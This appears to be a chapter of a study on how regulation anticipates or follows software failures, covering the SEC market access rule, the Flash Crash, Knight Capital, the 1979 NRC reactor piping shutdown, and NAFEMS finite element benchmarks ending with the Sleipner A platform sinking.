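### How the checks work

The market access rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, whether it trades for its customers or with its own money. The broker must run every order through automatic checks before it reaches the exchange, a requirement that ended naked access. The financial checks reject orders that would exceed a limit on credit or capital, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or similarity to other orders. Other checks block orders that break trading rules, such as those sent during a trading halt, and orders for securities that the customer may not trade. Only authorized people may use the trading systems, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

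With a few exceptions, the broker must have sole control of the checks, so that a customer cannot loosen them. The broker must also describe them in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The SEC left the size of the limits to each broker. Suppose that a broker gives a hedge fund a credit limit of $1 million, a figure the SEC used as an illustration. Suppose also that the broker sets a *price collar* of 10 percent, meaning that it rejects any order priced more than 10 percent away from the current quote. The fund's algorithm then develops the fault in the SEC's example:

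1. The algorithm sends an order to buy 300 shares at $20. The stock's current quote is $20, so the collar allows any price from $18 to $22, and the order passes.
2. The broker's system calculates the value of the order, $6,000, and adds it to the value of the orders that the fund has already entered. The total is below $1 million, so the order goes to the exchange.
3. The algorithm repeats the order 1,000 times a second. Each copy has a sensible price and passes the collar.
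4. After 166 orders, the total is $996,000. The next order would bring it to $1,002,000, so the system rejects that one and all the copies that follow.

The credit limit stopped the algorithm about a sixth of a second after the fault began. A check for duplicate orders might have stopped it sooner.

The collar blocks some mistaken orders that a credit limit would allow. The SEC gave the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but types an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so any credit limit that allows one also allows the other. But with the stock quoted at $2, the collar allows only prices from $1.80 to $2.20, so the broker's system rejects the mistaken order.

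The credit check counts orders when the customer enters them rather than when they trade, because a fast algorithm can build up a dangerous exposure in between. Some trading firms objected that they cancel most of their orders, so counting all of them would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC agreed to let brokers discount unfilled orders using a reasonable model of how many would lead to trades. The limit then depends on the model's accuracy, which the SEC expects brokers to keep checking.

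None of these checks depends on knowing why an algorithm sent an order, which is one reason to ask later whether similar limits would suit AI agents. But they apply to one broker or customer at a time, so they would not have prevented the selling of October 1987, when many institutions sold at once and may all have been within their limits.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, investors were already worried about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m., according to the official report as quoted by TraderPlanet, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of future on the S&P 500, to protect its existing investments. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the company used an algorithm that set its sales at 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. The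 algorithm did not consider how far the price had fallen or how quickly it was selling.

High-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. Trading volume then rose, and because the selling algorithm tied its sales to volume, it sold faster (CNNMoney, 2010). Buyers were becoming scarce even though volume was high. Arbitrage traders spread the fall from futures to other markets, much as they had in 1987. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a US futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

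The Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that investors traded about 2 billion shares worth $56 billion in the twenty minutes after 2:40 p.m. Over 98 percent of the shares changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 percent away from the 2:40 price, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Certain trading firms had a duty to quote prices at all times and had met it with absurd quotes they never expected anyone to accept.

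The exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body cancelled these trades after the market closed. The Flash Crash was a near miss for the people who had made them, but anyone who had sold at 50 percent below the earlier price bore the loss.

The market access rule would probably not have stopped the sale that set off the crash, even if it had been in force. The mutual fund company intended to sell, and nothing in these accounts suggests that its orders exceeded a credit limit or had the wrong price. A price collar might have blocked some of the penny trades, but one based on the current quote offers little protection once that quote has collapsed.

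Regulators responded to the crash with other measures. By late May the SEC was working with the exchanges on limits that would pause trading in a single stock if its price moved too far. A trial of these pauses began in June, according to WatersTechnology, and a trial of new procedures for cancelling trades began in September. The pauses were plainly reactive and took about a month to introduce, while the market access rule, which the SEC had proposed before the crash, did not bind brokers until July 2011.

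### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after the market access rule began to apply to the firm, one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, reconstructs how this happened.

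The program was a router, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had tracked how many shares Power Peg bought or sold, so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program but didn't test whether Power Peg still worked, so nobody knew that it would now keep sending orders indefinitely.

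In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight ran the router on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. No one noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

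On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of smaller ones, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router malfunctioned.

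Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses.

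Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement of the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

Knight had checks, but most of them came too early. It examined customers' orders before they reached the router, but did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It had a price collar of 9.5 percent, but the collar did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main risk-monitoring tool displayed trades only after they had happened. It sent no automatic warnings, and whoever was watching the screen had to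 remember the limits.

The rule required firms to check their total exposure and screen for mistaken orders before an order reached the market. Knight's failure is therefore poor evidence that the rule's requirements were wrong. If Knight had linked a limit of around $2 million to its router, it would have lost a tiny fraction of what it did. The SEC also said that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the event. However, the SEC was judging its own rule, and the case settled, so its findings were never tested at trial.

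The case is better evidence about how the rule was enforced. The rule relied on the broker's own reviews and its chief executive's annual certificate, and a broker could trade without the SEC first approving its checks. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the company's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which was not what the rule required him to certify. The SEC found that this was a drafting error that he had not noticed.

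The SEC's expectations may have contributed to Knight's confidence in its controls. In 2010 the SEC was most worried about customers with naked access. It wrote that brokers trading for themselves or handling orders in the traditional way would in many cases find their existing controls largely sufficient. Knight's compliance staff concluded the same about their own company, though there is no evidence that they relied on the SEC's remark.

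Knight had also missed a warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set real prices, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. AECL had responded similarly at Hamilton, where it modified a switch but not the software.

The Knight case shows that a binding norm adopted in advance can fail to prevent the kind of accident it was written for. Readers cannot infer from the case how often the rule has worked, because there is no loss to investigate when a broker's system rejects a runaway stream of orders.

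### Later rules

In November 2014 the SEC replaced its voluntary reviews with a binding rule, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (Regulation SCI). It applies to exchanges, clearing agencies, large private trading systems and the services that publish market prices. These organizations must have written policies to keep their systems reliable and secure, test their backup systems together with their members, review their systems every year, and report serious problems to the SEC.

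Treasury & Risk (2014) reported that the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, had vowed to make the voluntary standards mandatory after a fault in Nasdaq's price-reporting system stopped trading in all Nasdaq-listed stocks for three hours in August 2013. But the SEC had already proposed Regulation SCI in March 2013, so the Nasdaq failure can't have prompted the proposal, though it may have strengthened the case for it.

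The SEC gave several reasons for Regulation SCI, including the markets' growing dependence on complex technology, the weakness of a voluntary program, and a series of failures at exchanges. One of these failures disrupted Facebook's initial public offering in 2012, on which UBS reported losing $356 million. Regulation SCI was therefore largely reactive, but no single disaster produced it. It did not cover ordinary brokers' order routers, so it left open the gap that Knight had exposed.

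Two months after the Knight loss, the SEC held a public discussion on trading technology. Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, told the meeting that "we cannot build an unsinkable ship and cannot build unfailable software". The SEC cited her when it acknowledged that no rule could eliminate every failure.

The European Union's rules apply to the trading firms themselves. They are part of MiFID II, a law on financial markets that the European Commission proposed in 2011, after the Flash Crash and before the Knight loss, and that took effect in January 2018. A detailed regulation under it, known as RTS 6, requires firms to test their algorithms before using them, limit the price and size of orders, monitor their trading in real time, and assess their own compliance every year. Firms must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.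 Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect its router, which kept trading while staff tried to find the fault.

The United States did not adopt a comparable rule for futures, although the Flash Crash had begun in the futures market. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates that market, proposed Regulation AT. It would have required risk controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges, and registration for some firms that trade with their own money. Firms objected most strongly to a provision that would have given the agency access to their algorithms' source code. The agency revised the proposal in 2016, withdrew it in 2020, and adopted a short set of principles for exchanges instead. The Flash Crash and the Knight loss were recent and well known when the agency proposed Regulation AT, but they were not enough to get it adopted.

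The best recent evidence on how well firms follow such rules comes from Britain, which kept the European requirements after leaving the EU. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British markets, examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the ten firms in the sample had improved their management of algorithms since an earlier review in 2018. The regulator still found material weaknesses in testing, in compliance staff's oversight, and in how firms watched for market abuse. According to *FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS, most of the firms understood their obligations, but compliance varied widely. Linklaters, another law firm, notes that some policies were out of date.

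The review covered only ten firms, and it measured how well they followed the rules, not how often their algorithms went wrong. But the SEC also found poor testing and incomplete documents at Knight, and the British firms had been under binding rules for more than seven years.

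## Reactor piping software: a shutdown ordered over a coding error

On 13 March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours. Engineers had designed the reactors' piping with a program that could understate the stress an earthquake would cause. No pipe had failed, and the error had hurt nobody.

The reactors were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had analyzed piping in all five with a program called PIPESTRESS. NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) traces the fault to SHOCK 2, the subroutine that combined the loads from different directions of shaking. Surry 2 was already off for repairs, and Beaver Valley's owner, Duquesne Light, had stopped generating power there on 9 March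 while it waited for new calculations.

Denton, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, issued the orders under the Atomic Energy Act (Denton, 1979). The shutdown took effect immediately, though owners had 20 days to answer or ask for a hearing. Denton worried most about the backup systems. A reactor has more than one way to cool its fuel, so a single broken pipe should not cause a disaster. But Stone & Webster had used the same program on the backups, so an earthquake could make the main and backup systems fail together.

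### The overweight valve

Beaver Valley's safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor if it loses coolant, had 14 one-way check valves that were heavier than the drawings from their maker, Velan, had shown. In 1978 Stone & Webster recalculated the stresses in the system's pipes, partly because of the valve weights and partly because of a planned change to the system. It used a newer program, NUPIPE. The extra weight made little difference, but some stresses were higher than the original analysis had shown.

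In June 1979 the NRC (1979) sent Congress a chronology of what happened next. On 26 October 1978, Duquesne Light reported the high stresses and blamed errors in hand calculations. Two weeks later it withdrew this explanation, because Stone & Webster had analyzed the lines by computer and found them acceptable. On 6 December it reported that corrective action was complete and only one pipe needed changes. In that report it mentioned that the two programs added forces differently, but described the older method as accepted for plants of Beaver Valley's generation.

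In early November, an NRC inspector asked whether the error affected other pipes or other plants. The inspector kept asking, but several phone calls to the site and a December meeting with Stone & Webster did not settle the matter. In January the regional office asked headquarters to review it, and the request then passed between departments for weeks.

On 1 March, NRC staff asked to see a run of the program. Stone & Webster did not hand over such data, so its engineers brought a run to a meeting a week later. The staff arrived believing that both programs were sound and that somebody had modeled the pipes wrongly. At the meeting they learned how SHOCK 2 added loads. By 12 March, the first recalculations had shown stresses above the allowed limits in the pipes as well as their supports.

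The NRC wrote this chronology to answer a complaint about delay, but it reflects poorly on the agency, which took more than four months to get from the first report to the cause. The weight error was lucky, because without it and the planned change, Stone & Webster might not have run the same pipes through two programs.

### Why earthquake loads must not cancel

An earthquake shakes a plant sideways and up and down at once, and each direction of shaking puts its own load on a pipe. Suppose that horizontal shaking contributes +10 units to the load at one point and vertical shaking contributes −8, where the signs show which way the pipe is pushed. There are three ways to combine them:

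- Algebraic addition keeps the signs: 10 − 8 = 2.
- Adding absolute values ignores the signs: 10 + 8 = 18.
- The square root of the sum of the squares gives √(10² + 8²) = √164, or about 12.8.

SHOCK 2 used algebraic addition. If the support at that point can safely carry 10 units, the first method puts the load at a fifth of that limit, while the third puts it 28 percent over.

The numbers 10 and −8 are peaks, the largest loads that each direction of shaking is likely to cause during the earthquake. The calculation does not show when each peak occurs. The ground moves back and forth, so a load of +10 at one moment can be −10 soon afterwards. If that happens just as the vertical load reaches −8, the total is −18. Subtracting one load from the other would be safe only if they always peaked together and in opposite directions. The absolute sum covers the worst case, while the square root method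 accounts for the peaks seldom coinciding.

Algebraic addition is correct in a *time-history analysis*, which follows the load from instant to instant, because the signs then describe forces acting at the same moment. Such an analysis takes far more computation, and Stone & Webster had not done one.

The size of the error depended on the layout of each pipe. If both loads in the example had been positive, SHOCK 2 would have given 18, the most cautious answer. Engineers therefore could not correct the old results by multiplying them by a safety factor, and had to analyze the pipes again. In an NRC staff memo, *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, Kenneke (1979) put the work at more than 200 computer runs, each of which an engineer had to review in detail.

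"Coding error" is a slightly misleading name for this fault. Stone & Webster's *Report on the Reanalysis of Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979) describes SHOCK 2 as using an earlier method of combining loads that the NRC no longer accepted. By that account, the code did what its programmers intended, and checking it against its specification would have found no error.

Other companies had used the method too. NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* includes a letter about ADLPIPE, a piping program that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little licensed to companies in several countries. ADLPIPE added loads algebraically if a user entered all the directions of shaking in one analysis. Its developer, I. W. Dingwell, conceded that the loads could cancel to zero within one mode (a single pattern of vibration) but argued that the total over all the modes would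 not be far wrong.

### Earlier checks on reactor software

Regulators had found a serious fault in reactor software about nine years earlier. From the 1950s, engineers used computers to simulate accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, describes how crude the early programs were. One from 1959 modeled a single fuel rod, although a modern reactor has thousands. In the 1960s, the manufacturer Westinghouse had a program called FLASH that divided the reactor system into only three volumes, because a finer division could take days to run.

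Engineers expected better programs to show that their designs were safer than they needed to be. In 1970 Westinghouse introduced SATAN, a program that used 70 volumes. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, found errors in it that indicated the company's emergency cooling system might fail in an accident. In Wellock's account, this discovery, rather than an accident, helped lead to a major 1972 hearing on emergency cooling and the programs themselves, after which the government paid for better programs.

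The checks on piping programs had a more routine origin. In 1973 the regulator's staff noticed that companies were using more and more stress programs, all of which the staff would have to examine when reviewing license applications. They decided to write benchmarks (test problems with known answers) and ask applicants to solve them. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York worked out the answers with a widely available program from the University of California. The first five problems, published in December 1977, ranged from a simple structure under a steady load to a reactor's main cooling pipes in an earthquake. Practicing engineers later published their own benchmarks.

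By then the regulator had also addressed the error itself in its guidance. Regulatory Guide 1.92, issued in December 1974, set out acceptable ways to combine earthquake loads. The guide covered plants whose applications arrived after April 1975, and the staff did not check how engineers had designed the older ones. These norms were anticipatory, but they were not applied to the five reactors that the NRC shut down in 1979.

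### From five reactors to the whole industry

The NRC sent its information notice to every holder of a reactor license or construction permit on 23 March, ten days after the orders. The notice required no reply, but the NRC wrote that specific actions for plant owners would follow. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island* describes this as the most serious accident in American nuclear power, although it killed and injured nobody.

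The NRC issued the promised instructions on 14 April. NRC's *Bulletin 79-07* (1979) told all owners to take four steps:

1. Find out whether anyone had used algebraic addition on the plant's safety-related pipes, and list the systems affected.
2. Send the NRC the relevant parts of any program that used it.
3. Confirm that somebody had checked every piping program against benchmark problems or another program, and say which.
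4. If the method had been used, submit a plan for reanalysis and estimate how well the plant could withstand an earthquake in the meantime.

Operating plants had 10 days to respond to the bulletin, and plants under construction had 45. The NRC could enforce it through its power over licenses, which it had just used on five reactors.

Although the bulletin followed the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had announced further action before the accident, and the bulletin cites only the piping error and the shutdown orders. The accident may have made owners quicker to comply, but it cannot have prompted the orders, which came before it. Since the error was a near miss, both the orders and the bulletin were anticipatory.

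The NRC also checked the programs that owners were using for the new calculations. Its staff read parts of the code, had the owners solve benchmark problems, and had Brookhaven independently analyze a typical pipe from each affected plant. The answers were acceptably close.

### What the reanalysis found

By October 1979, the NRC knew that engineers had used algebraic addition for 25 operating reactors, including the original five, and four under construction. In most of them, the method affected only a few systems. The NRC did not order the other 20 operating reactors to shut down, although the owner of the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina shut them down voluntarily.

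The physical repairs were small for a five-month shutdown. At Beaver Valley, six pipe supports needed modification, three needed new snubbers (a type of shock absorber), and at least one pipe junction needed reinforcement. The count was low partly because newer rules let engineers drop one of the original loads. Even without that load, about 5 percent of the calculated stresses and loads would have exceeded their limits in shaking well below the plant's design level, possibly as little as 40 percent of it. The NRC expected an earthquake that strong at the site once every several hundred years or more.

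The review also found that builders had installed some pipes and supports incorrectly. An appendix to the NRC's *Bulletin 79-14*, issued on 2 July 1979, attributes most of the overstressed pipes at Surry 1 to these errors. Some supports were in the wrong place or of the wrong type, and some pipes followed a different route from that on the drawings. Even a correct program would have given wrong results from those drawings. The NRC told all owners to inspect their pipes and compare them with the information in their earthquake calculations.

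*Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07*, a report for the NRC by the contractor Parameter, Inc., found that the agency could close the bulletin for 111 of 124 plants and proposed further checks at the other 13. This is good evidence that owners complied, but it doesn't show how many pipes would have broken in a strong earthquake, and none struck the plants. A magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck about 10 kilometers from Maine Yankee on 17 April, while the plant was shut down, but it was too weak to damage anything.

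### The case against the shutdown

The Iranian revolution had disrupted the world's oil supply when the NRC issued its orders, and most of the replacement power came from burning oil. Goldin (1979), a member of the public, wrote to the NRC's chairman six days later. Protection against a major earthquake might be worth paying for over a reactor's 40-year life, Goldin argued, but "betting the consumer's money" on one within three months was ridiculous. Goldin wanted the NRC to lift the order while it assessed the danger. The NRC gave Senator Hart these figures for the cost of replacement power, after subtracting the nuclear fuel saved:

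| Reactor | Net cost per day | End of the shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | $450,000 | 24 May 1979 |
| FitzPatrick | $330,000 | 14 August 1979 |
| Surry 1 | $340,000 | 22 August 1979 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | $160,000 | August 1979 |
| Surry 2 | no estimate | still shut for repairs in October |

At these rates, the shutdown cost roughly $160 million. Devanney, a present-day critic of the NRC, estimates $350 million or more, but that assumes 180,000 extra barrels of oil a day. The NRC's figures add up to about 75,000, because Surry 2 was already off and Beaver Valley's owner replaced its power mainly with coal.

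The earthquake risk was small. Denton told Congress that the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at each site. The combined chance for the four sites over three months would be about the same. NRC staff warned that such estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten. Denton also testified that nuclear plants had large safety margins. The standards for hospitals and schools were 8 to 20 times less conservative, so pipes that failed in the calculations might well have held in an earthquake.

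Stone & Webster's witnesses suggested cheaper measures to Congress, such as running the reactors at lower power, keeping an earthquake watch, or adding staff. The NRC replied that lower power would not reduce the temperature or pressure in the pipes, that nobody could forecast earthquakes, and that extra staff were unlikely to change what happened during one. These replies answered the proposals well but did not address Goldin's point about the odds. Kenneke's memo acknowledges that nobody was weighing the risk of running the plants against the cost of closing them, partly because the effects of a severe earthquake were hard to predict. The agency's lawyers believed that it had no authority to consider broad economic factors such as oil imports. They also advised that it could let plants run while awaiting repairs if it found no undue risk to the public, so the NRC's case rested on its judgment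 that the risk was undue.

Owners could also complain that the rules had changed. When regulators first reviewed these plants, they had no specific guidance on combining earthquake loads. Some design firms added the loads algebraically, while others used absolute values or the square root method. The NRC accepted this history but called the algebraic method "clearly unacceptable today". It held the plants to a binding requirement that safety systems withstand earthquakes, whatever method their designers had used.

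The four years between the 1974 guide and the shutdown are harder to excuse. The Reactor Safety Study, a large federal assessment of nuclear risk published in 1975, used Surry as one of its model plants, and its reviewers came close to finding the error. They noticed that the program combined forces incorrectly, but thought it added absolute values and concluded that the results erred on the safe side. The NRC later estimated that the newly found weaknesses in earthquake design made a core meltdown three to four times as likely as the study had calculated.

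Senator Hart asked why the NRC had closed five plants within days over a calculation, yet let some reactors of the same make as Three Mile Island keep running after a real accident. The NRC answered that it had judged the piping risk to be at least as high. One earthquake could break a cooling pipe and disable the emergency system meant to handle the break. The accident had required several actions in a particular order, and a repeat within weeks seemed unlikely. After a further review, the NRC also had the other reactors of that make shut down temporarily for modifications.

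## Finite element software: benchmarks eight years before a platform sank

In 1983 the British government set up an agency to improve the reliability of software that calculates stresses in structures. The agency published test problems, and software companies in several countries adopted them. In 1991 the concrete base of a gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord, partly because its designers had relied on a badly wrong result from this kind of software.

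### How the finite element method works

The software uses the *finite element method*, which engineers introduced in the mid-1950s. A straight beam under an even load has a textbook formula for its stresses, but a curved concrete wall that joins two others does not. The method replaces such a structure with a model made of small, simple pieces:

1. The engineer divides the structure into *elements*, such as triangles, rectangles or bricks, that meet at points called nodes. The whole pattern is the *mesh*.
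2. The engineer enters the stiffness of the material, the loads, and the places where something holds the structure still.
3. The program assumes that the material inside each element moves in a simple way, for example that the movement changes evenly from one node to the next.
4. It sets up equations that link the forces at the nodes to the movements of the nodes, and solves them all together.
5. From the movements it works out how much each element has stretched or distorted, and from that the stress.

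The assumption about movement makes the answer approximate. Near a sharp corner, stress can change a lot over a short distance, and a few large elements cannot capture that change. More elements usually make the answer more accurate but take more computing time. The engineer can also choose elements with extra nodes, which can bend in more complicated ways.

*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) is a study of the Norwegian accident based on company documents and interviews with the designers. It points out that engineers had no fixed rule for how many elements to use or how regular their shapes had to be. They relied on experience and had to weigh accuracy against the cost of computer time. Two competent engineers with the same program could therefore calculate different stresses for the same wall.

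### The founding of NAFEMS

In the early 1970s, an engineer named John Robinson observed that mistakes in programs and models were common. Robinson thought that "only time separated the community from computer-aided catastrophe", according to NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016). The main users of the finite element method then included American aerospace companies, which maintained their own programs or their own versions of NASTRAN, a program first written for NASA. Bartholomew (2016) traces the idea for the British agency to that industry.

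As computers became cheaper in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many more firms began to use the method. According to the official history of NAFEMS, people in industry and universities worried about the accuracy of the method and the software, and lobbied the government to act. The Department of Trade and Industry paid for a project at the National Engineering Laboratory in East Kilbride, Scotland. In 1983 the project led to the National Agency for Finite Element Methods and Standards, soon known as NAFEMS. Robinson was one of its founders.

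The official history mentions no accident. Neither does the summary of *Finite Element Education Survey* (Mair, Hodge and Creechan, 1985), published two years after the agency was founded. It attributes the founding to the importance of the finite element method in designing and validating engineering products.

If an accident did prompt the lobbying, it was most likely the collapse of the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut. Its steel roof fell under the weight of snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game. Nobody was hurt. The designers had relied on a computer analysis that treated the bars at the top of the frame as firmly braced against buckling, but the real joints braced them much less.

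Benchmarks are a form of verification. They test whether a program solves its equations correctly, so they would have been an odd response to the Hartford collapse. The engineers there had modeled a stronger frame than the one the builders put up, and even a perfect program would have wrongly reassured them. People who lobbied for the agency may well have talked about the collapse, but the agency's early work was not aimed at that kind of mistake.

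Judging by NAFEMS's own documents, its benchmarks were not a reaction to the Hartford collapse. Whether they were anticipatory depends on what caused the collapse. They were if the cause was the engineers' assumptions, but not if it was the computer analysis, because NAFEMS would then have come after a serious loss.

### A plate with a known answer

A NAFEMS benchmark usually fits on a single sheet that gives the shape of an object, its material, the loads on it, and the answer a good program should reach. Davies, Fenner and Lewis wrote a report for NAFEMS on how experts designed several of the tests. They note that the process is difficult, which is not apparent from the short format.

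The first test in the linear elastic series, LE1, uses a flat elliptical plate with an elliptical hole. *Linear elastic* means the material stretches in proportion to the load and springs back afterwards. Because the plate is symmetrical, the engineer needs to model only a quarter of it. A pressure of 10 megapascals (MPa, a unit of stress) pulls outward on the outer edge. The engineer must find the stress at one point on the edge of the hole, where the target is 92.7 MPa.

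Abaqus' *LE1*, a page from the manual of a widely used commercial program, reports what the program calculated with different elements on a coarse and a fine mesh:

| Type of element | Coarse mesh | Fine mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle with 3 nodes | 51.0 MPa (45% low) | 71.3 MPa (23% low) |
| Four-sided, 4 nodes | 66.7 MPa (28% low) | 84.5 MPa (9% low) |
| Four-sided, 4 nodes, simplified calculation | 40.5 MPa (56% low) | 56.2 MPa (39% low) |
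| Triangle with 6 nodes | 89.1 MPa (4% low) | 94.0 MPa (1% high) |
| Four-sided, 8 nodes | 84.5 MPa (9% low) | 92.8 MPa (0.1% high) |

The simple elements gave too low a figure because they cannot follow the steep rise in stress near the hole and smooth it out. None of these results came from a programming error. Every type of element came closer to the target with a finer mesh, but the type of element matters as much as the number. *The Standard NAFEMS Benchmarks* (2018), by the American software company ESRD, reports that the company's program came within 0.05 percent of the target with only four elements, because it lets the material inside each element move in much more complicated ways.

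A software company can use the test to find mistakes in its program, since the results should approach 92.7 as the mesh gets finer. An engineer can also use it to learn how fine a mesh a particular element needs before trusting that element on a real structure.

NAFEMS published various programs' results, and according to its official history, the software industry quickly adopted the tests. NAFEMS has an interest in saying so, but others support the claim. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began using the benchmarks in 2003 to check the laboratory's own programs. Their report, *NAFEMS Finite Element Benchmarks for MDG Code Verification* (2004), describes essentially all the major companies selling such software for solid structures as members of NAFEMS. No law required any of this. Companies probably took part because good published results helped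 them sell their programs and poor ones would embarrass them.

No licensing authority backed the NAFEMS tests, unlike the benchmarks that American regulators had commissioned for reactor piping programs in the 1970s. An engineer could design a structure with a program that had never run the tests, and many engineers who used a tested program had probably never seen them.

### The loss of Sleipner A

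Sleipner A was to produce gas in the North Sea for Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company. It would stand on a hollow concrete base 110 meters high, which Norwegian Contractors was building near Stavanger. The base had 24 large cells, four of which extended upward as shafts to support the deck. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed 32 small triangular spaces called *tricells*.

To attach the deck, the builders had to sink the base until only the tops of the shafts showed, float the deck over it, and then raise the base again. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater as the base went down. Their walls had to hold that water back from the shafts. The base would be under its greatest water pressure during this step, because it would sit about 20 meters higher in the water once in use.

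On 23 August 1991, the crew was lowering the base in a test and had about 5 meters to go when they heard a loud bang from inside at 5:49 a.m., then two smaller ones. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts, far more than the pumps could remove. The base sank 18 minutes later and imploded on the way down. Seismic stations recorded the impact as a magnitude 3 tremor, and only rubble and bent steel remained.

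All 22 people on board escaped without injury, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. Wackers, who had access to the internal reports of the separate investigations by Statoil and Norwegian Contractors, also writes that everyone got off and no lives were lost. Wackers explains that there was no public inquiry because the accident caused no deaths or environmental damage. Reports of deaths may come from confusion with a 1985 accident in the same fjord, when a concrete-mixing barge moored beside another platform capsized, killing 10 of the 22 people aboard.

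The financial loss was large, but its exact size is uncertain. The base alone had cost 1.3 billion kroner, or $194 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991). *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) gives the usual figure for the total loss, about $700 million. Lindberg puts the insurance payments at 2.3 billion kroner, about $340 million at the 1991 exchange rate. The $700 million must therefore include other losses, perhaps the income from delayed gas production, which Collins and colleagues valued at up to $1 million a day.

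### What went wrong in the design

Norwegian Contractors had built eleven similar bases, but Sleipner A was the first for which it did its own *global analysis*, the calculation of forces throughout the structure. An outside firm had offered to do the work in about twice the time the company estimated for its own team. The team did most of the analysis in the autumn and winter of 1988–89, using NASTRAN and a model with 23,000 elements.

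The team thinned the walls to make the base lighter, but then found that the tricell walls were too long for their new thickness. Thickening them would have added weight, so the designers filled the sharp corners of each tricell with concrete, which shortened the unsupported part of the wall. Their colleagues thought this was a smart solution. However, the filled corners took up space in the mesh, which reduced the number of elements along each wall from six to four. Some of those elements were also skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees off a right angle.

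The resulting error was in the *shear force*, which tends to make one slice of the wall slide past the next. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reported that Statoil's investigators found the calculated shear was only 53 percent of the correct value. It was therefore 47 percent too low, the figure in a widely copied summary of SINTEF's work. SINTEF was the research institute that advised the investigators. NAFEMS gives 45 percent and Wackers 43, but these small differences do not affect the explanation. When NAFEMS set up a simplified tricell with similarly distorted elements, the shear was about 48 percent wrong at the point where the program calculated it.

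Because of the low shear figure, the engineers put too little steel in the wall. Concrete resists shear poorly on its own, so designers add *stirrups*, thin steel bars that run through the thickness of a wall and tie it together. In the tricell walls, the stirrups stopped just below the place that failed. Other bars, with a steel plate at each end, crossed the corner of the tricell, but they were only about a meter long, and the crack ran around their ends.

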